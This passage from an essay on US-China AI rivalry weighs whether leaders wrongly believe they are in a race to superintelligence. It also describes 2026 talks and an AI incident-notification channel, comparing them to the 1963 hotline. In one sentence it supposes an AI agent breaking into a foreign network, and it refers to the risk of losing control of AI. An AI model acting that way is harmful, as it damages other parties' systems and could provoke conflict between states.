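If leaders' beliefs matter most, the priority is to make those beliefs accurate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public statements of such an aim, and they suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd for a country in a desperate race.

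Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, since a government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it. But if American leaders race because they wrongly think China is racing, China may conclude that it must race too. Leaders also need a realistic view of the chance of losing control, because in Grace's game that chance determines whether racing is worthwhile.

These recommendations depend on one another. The blockade was useful in 1962 because Kennedy wanted an alternative to an attack, but a pause for testing will be useless to a company or government determined not to stop. Leaders who think there is nothing to fear will have little interest in inspections.

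### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Contacts between the two governments grew quickly in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials think such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

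On 10 November Bessent said the next stage would take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share testing methods and keep competing. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

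These arrangements resemble the hotline of 1963 much more than the test ban. They could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, for instance if an AI agent broke into a foreign network and the victims mistook it for a state attack, but they don't restrict the race itself. The two governments reached them within weeks of dismissing warnings from the AI industry as a trick to help the other side. This counts a little against premise 3, though neither side has yet given up anything it wanted to build.

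A government may also hesitate to use the channel, because reporting an incident reveals a weakness. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such details mattered in October 1962, when the American explanation of the signals telling Soviet submarines to surface probably never reached the submarines.
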